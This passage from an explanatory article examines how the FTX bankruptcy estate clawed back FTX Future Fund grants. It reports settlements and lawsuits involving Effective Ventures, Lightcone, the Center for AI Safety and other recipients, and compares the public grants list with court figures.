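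It was also unclear at first whom grantees should repay. In November the estate had no procedure for taking money back, and Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the law allowed grantees to return it. In December the estate published an email address for people who wanted to repay. It warned that giving an equal sum to another charity would not protect them, so a grantee who did this might have to pay twice. ProPublica announced its decision to return the money that month but did not reach an agreement with the estate until November 2023, after it was clear which entities should get the money.

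Some grantees had a more self-interested reason to wait. Mark Felger, a bankruptcy lawyer, had heard from about a dozen people who had received between $100,000 and $2 million from the fund. In April 2023 he told Howcroft that none of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand letter, and that many would "sit tight". The estate had two years from the bankruptcy to file claims, and it was unclear how hard it would pursue small ones. It had threatened to charge interest, but only from the date it took a recipient to court, so waiting for a letter cost little. The moral case might also weaken if FTX's customers were repaid in full, and ARC said it might then change its decision.

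Grantees who still had the money could put off deciding about repayment by setting it aside, as ARC did in 2022. This kept repayment possible without committing them to a sum or a recipient. Setting money aside was much harder for someone living on a grant, or for an organisation with no other funder, because they would have had to stop work.

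## What the estate's records and claims show

The estate's lawyers had their own list, which was much longer than the public one. In March 2024 the bankruptcy court appointed an independent examiner to review the investigations into FTX, and the examiner's report came out that May. The examiner wrote, in a passage that Open Philanthropy posted on the EA Forum, that the estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had supplied a list of more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies.

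The 1,200 donations are over ten times the number of entries in the July copy of the grants list, and more than four times the number of awards the Future Fund had counted by mid-June. But the donations cover all of FTX's charitable giving, so many had nothing to do with the Future Fund. The passage doesn't explain how the lawyers compiled their list or mention the fund's website, and whether they used the public list is undocumented.

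The lawyers pursued the largest donations first, then the next-largest group, and finally worked with a second firm, Landis, on smaller ones. They concluded that pursuing the smallest would probably cost more than it would recover. By May 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. It also recovered some money through lawsuits, including one settlement that *FTX Strikes $16M Deal To End Donations Clawback Suit* (Wittenberg, 2024) reported in January 2024.

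It is unclear how small a donation had to be for the lawyers not to pursue it. Open Philanthropy knew of many people with grants under $50,000 who had received clawback letters, as Kovite had predicted. Suing over those grants would have made little sense, though, because a senior lawyer billing $2,000 an hour would use up a $25,000 grant in twelve and a half hours. The estate also didn't have to file its smaller settlements publicly, which helps explain why outsiders can name only a few of the 50 nonprofits.

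### Effective Ventures

The largest known repayment of grant money came from Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one British and one American, that legally housed several effective altruism projects. Effective Ventures announced that the two charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and the FTX Foundation in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million includes this payment, the payment makes up nearly two fifths of that sum.

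The grants list shows $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, about half of what Effective Ventures repaid. Other projects account for much of the difference. A commenter in a forum thread started by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, went through the estate's court filing on the American charity. The charity had received $22.54 million in 2022, mostly for the Centre for Effective Altruism and Longview. Another $2.5 million was for the Atlas Fellowship, and about $750,000 each went to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity, and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small grantmaker. The British charity returned the remaining $4,246,503 of the repayment.

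The July copy's entries for these projects total $34.64 million, about 29 percent more than Effective Ventures repaid. The copy lists $13.94 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, $15 million for Longview, $5 million for Atlas and $700,000 for Giving What We Can, but nothing for the Long-Term Future Fund. Most of the excess comes from the two largest entries, which total $28.94 million. At most about $18.5 million of that reached the American charity. Even if all the British charity's money was for the same two projects, more than $6 million is unaccounted for. FTX may never have paid it, or may have paid it to another organisation.

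The estate gave up on about $2.7 million that the American charity had received in 2018 and 2019, outside the two-year federal lookback. The commenter thought the defences were much better for the 2018 money, partly because it would be harder to show that Alameda was insolvent so early. The commenter's best guess was that Effective Ventures had concluded it had no viable defence for the 2022 money.

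Effective Ventures could afford to repay everything because it still had some of the money, and the donor who had originally given the rest agreed to its use for the repayment. Habryka guessed that this donor was Open Philanthropy. Law360's *FTX Strikes Deal To Recoup $22.5M In Charitable Donations* reports that the American settlement needed a judge's approval, which the estate requested. The estate said in its request that suing many of the smaller groups that Effective Ventures had passed money to would be uneconomical, and that some of them might have further defences.

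In another case, two intermediaries split the repayment. GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, had received $1.5 million of FTX money through the New Venture Fund and passed it on to its top charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, minus legal and administrative costs. GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds in May 2024, which protected the top charities from clawbacks. Neither intermediary appears in the July copy.

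### Lightcone

The July copy lists $2 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, but Habryka put its FTX grants at about $4 million, and the estate sued for about $5 million. The other $1 million in the claim was an escrow deposit, which a third party holds until a sale closes. FTX had paid it on Lightcone's behalf for a sale that closed on 4 November 2022. FTX went bankrupt a week later, and the escrow company couldn't reach North Dimension, the FTX company it was trying to repay. Habryka said that Lightcone had never owned the deposit and had tried to put the estate in touch with whoever was holding it.

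The estate's complaint dated the transfers to 3 March, 8 July, 13 July, 18 August, 20 September and 3 October 2022. The last three fall within the 90-day preference period, but PacerMonitor's *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024), a copy of the court docket, classifies the case as a fraudulent transfer suit and has no code for a preference claim. This is consistent with the fact that a grant is hard to treat as payment of a debt.

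Five FTX companies, including Alameda Research and North Dimension, filed the suit on 13 May 2024. They sued the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), the charity that legally housed Lightcone, along with two Lightcone companies and the FTX Foundation. Suing the foundation is consistent with its never having joined the bankruptcy. The estate may have thought that payments passed through it.

In November 2023, CFAR asked the court to throw out a subpoena from the estate (Lever, 2023, *Effective Altruism Org Seeks To Quash FTX Subpoena*). Habryka admitted that he had not answered some of the estate's messages that year. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and those he interviewed told him to wait, because it wasn't clear that the estate was in a position to settle and the estate could use anything he said against him. He later thought that not replying had been "kind of a mistake".

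Lightcone had also spent or committed nearly all the money by the time FTX failed. It ran out of cash in early 2023 and was in the red until about the third quarter. Habryka tried to raise money for FTX's creditors from his two biggest funders. Open Philanthropy declined, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave barely enough to cover Lightcone's existing liabilities. He offered the estate about $700,000, or 17.5 cents per dollar of grants. The estate refused and made no counter-offer.

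In July 2024 the defence asked the court to dismiss the case, calling it "fatally flawed" (Lever, 2024, *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit*). The dispute ended in a settlement. Pollock, in *What Lightcone Infrastructure's financial crunch tells us about the effective altruism community*, quotes Lightcone as saying it returned around half of its Future Fund money and spent another 15 percent of the total on legal fees. On $4 million, that is roughly $2 million returned and $600,000 in fees.

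So Lightcone repaid about as much as the list showed, but only by coincidence, since the list included half of its grants and Lightcone returned half of the grant money. Fighting the case left it about $1.4 million better off than repaying everything would have. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year, and the final sum was nearly three times what he had first offered. In *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, Lightcone Infrastructure's fundraising appeal from late 2024, he wrote that LessWrong and Lightcone's conference venue needed about $3 million for the next twelve months.

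### The Center for AI Safety and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative

The July copy does not name the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on AI risks. Yet FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to it in 2022, according to a court motion described in Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). That is more than the largest AI entry in the July copy, Ought's $5 million.

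The money arrived between May and September, so some of it may have come within the preference period. The fund could have added an entry after July. The center may also have been the recipient of the staff-led AI award of about $5 million that is missing from the July copy. The size and timing fit, but no record ties the center to that award.

The estate already had a minimum figure for the payments, but it wanted a full account of them and any contracts, which could show what FTX had promised and whether it got anything in return. PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* reported the estate's account of its attempts to get this information. The center refused to provide it voluntarily, despite a phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October. On 10 October the estate sent a formal request for further talks and got no reply. It asked the court for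 a subpoena on 25 October. It is unclear whether the court agreed, or whether the center has repaid anything.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), which supports university research groups, has a $100,000 entry in the grants list for hiring an operations employee. It was also due to administer $155,000 for a machine-learning competition set in the video game Minecraft, but that entry is under the competition's name. Anyone who searched the recipients for BERI would therefore have missed more than half of the $255,000 total. BERI returned its FTX funds after settlement proceedings with the estate, but its notice on the EA Forum does not give the amount.

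### The suits of November 2024

The estate filed more than thirty lawsuits within a few days in November 2024, as its deadline for new claims arrived. Many were against crypto exchanges, political groups and business associates of FTX. In *Not just one bad apple*, White also found several against recipients of charitable money. Readers can compare the sums in those suits with the Future Fund's public grants list.

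| Recipient | July copy | Estate's or recipient's figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures | $13.94M for the Centre for Effective Altruism; $34.64M with three other projects | $26.8M received in 2022 | Repaid in full |
| Lightcone | $2M | About $4M in grants, plus a disputed $1M deposit | Returned about half of the grants |
| Center for AI Safety | No entry | At least $6.5M | Unclear |
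| BERI | $100,000, plus $155,000 to administer | Unclear | Returned its FTX funds |
| SecureBio | $1.2M | $1.2M | Sued; result unclear |
| Manifold Markets | $500,000 grant and $1M investment | $508,000 | Sued over the grant; result unclear |
| Nonlinear | $250,000 | About $570,000 | Sued; result unclear |
| Goodly Institute | No entry under that name | $680,000 | Sued; result unclear |
| On Ten Productions | No entry | $750,000 | Sued; result unclear |

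The list was accurate for SecureBio and very nearly accurate for Manifold's grant. Nonlinear, which ran projects for the effective altruism movement, had received more than twice its listed amount. The money to On Ten Productions was for a documentary about the origins of Covid-19.

Manifold's case is the most useful for seeing how the estate treated different kinds of payment. The $508,000 was for its charity prediction market, and White mentions no claim for the fund's $1 million investment. That fits the defence that a recipient gave value in return for a payment.

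These cases are probably not typical of the whole list. Large or disputed payments are more likely to appear in public court records, and the list may also have been least accurate for those payments. The listed amounts could have been much more accurate for grantees who settled quietly for small sums.

The suits also suggest how the estate meant to prove its claims. White quotes a standard passage from the charity complaints alleging that the largest donations went to associates of FTX insiders in the effective altruism movement. In a separate suit against the exchange Binance, the estate argued that FTX and its affiliates "certainly were balance-sheet insolvent by early 2021". If a court accepted that for the companies that paid the grants, the estate would have proved that they were insolvent at the time of every payment the Future Fund arranged.

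### After the deadline

The estate's two-year deadline for bringing clawback claims in the United States passed in November 2024. It could have sought an extension through its bankruptcy plan but apparently didn't. A recipient that the estate had not sued by then was probably safe, even if it had received a demand letter, because neither a letter nor negotiations over one extend the deadline.

The deadline did not end lawsuits that the estate had already filed or protect anyone who had signed a tolling agreement, in which a potential defendant agrees to extend the time for suing, usually so that the two sides can keep negotiating. The estate might also be able to sue grantees abroad under their own country's law. One grantee in New Zealand planned to wait out a six-year limit there before feeling completely sure that the risk was over, but doubted that the estate would hire local lawyers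 over a fairly small grant. Another grantee, who thought the estate's home jurisdiction set the deadline, concluded that the risk was over and gave the entire grant to charity.

In July 2025, the estate agreed to drop six older suits against political organisations over about $28.75 million in donations, according to *FTX Ends 6 Suits Over Political Donations In Ch. 11* (Wittenberg, 2025).

Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited to help with FTX's giving, was owed bonus pay and wanted $650,000 of it to go to a nonprofit. The trust that now collects money for FTX's creditors opposed the payment, lost in the bankruptcy court and appealed. The dispute was over his bonus, not the clawback of a Future Fund grant. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-FTX Employee Fights to Give Bonus to Effective Altruist Group* (2025) named the nonprofit as Manifold for Charity, but the following January its *FTX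 Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026) named 1Day Sooner, a health advocacy group with a $350,000 entry in the July copy.

Manifold Markets' *What percentage of FTX Future Fund grant funds will ultimately be returned*, a small play-money prediction market, puts the expected share at 26 percent. It covers only grants that the fund listed on its website and FTX paid, and excludes investments. The estimate is little more than an informed guess, because the market has few traders and the smaller settlements aren't public.

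### Full repayment and the case for returning grants

While the estate was still pursuing charities, it announced that FTX's customers would get all their money back. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the estate expected to recover as much as $16.3 billion and owed about $11 billion. Most customers would receive about 118 percent of their claims, and some up to 142 percent.

The charities' money made almost no difference to this result, and customers would have got back the full value of their claims without it. The $70 million that the examiner reported is less than half a percent of $16.3 billion, and the estate made more than twelve times as much by selling its shares in Anthropic.

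That weakens the moral argument for returning a grant, as ARC had anticipated. But the 118 percent is based on what customers' holdings were worth when FTX filed for bankruptcy, and crypto prices had risen since. Bitcoin was up more than 190 percent, so a customer who had held one bitcoin would get enough to buy back only about two fifths of one. Some customers objected to the plan for this reason, and a grantee who agreed with them could still think the money was owed.

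However, many of the original customers had sold their claims to investors, at first for a few cents on the dollar. The three largest buyers held more than $1.3 billion in claims. Some of the benefit of a returned grant would therefore have gone to hedge funds, and a grantee who wanted to help the people FTX had harmed could reasonably have hesitated to return the money.

The estate sued despite the prospect of full repayment. It filed the Lightcone case the same month that it announced the figures, and it sued SecureBio, Manifold and the others six months later. Recipients who repaid might have been able to recover the money, since bankruptcy law can give someone who returns a clawed-back payment a creditor's claim for the same amount. Such a claim is often worth little, but FTX expected to pay its creditors in full. However, a settlement could waive the claim, and a grantee who had given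 FTX nothing in return might struggle to establish it.
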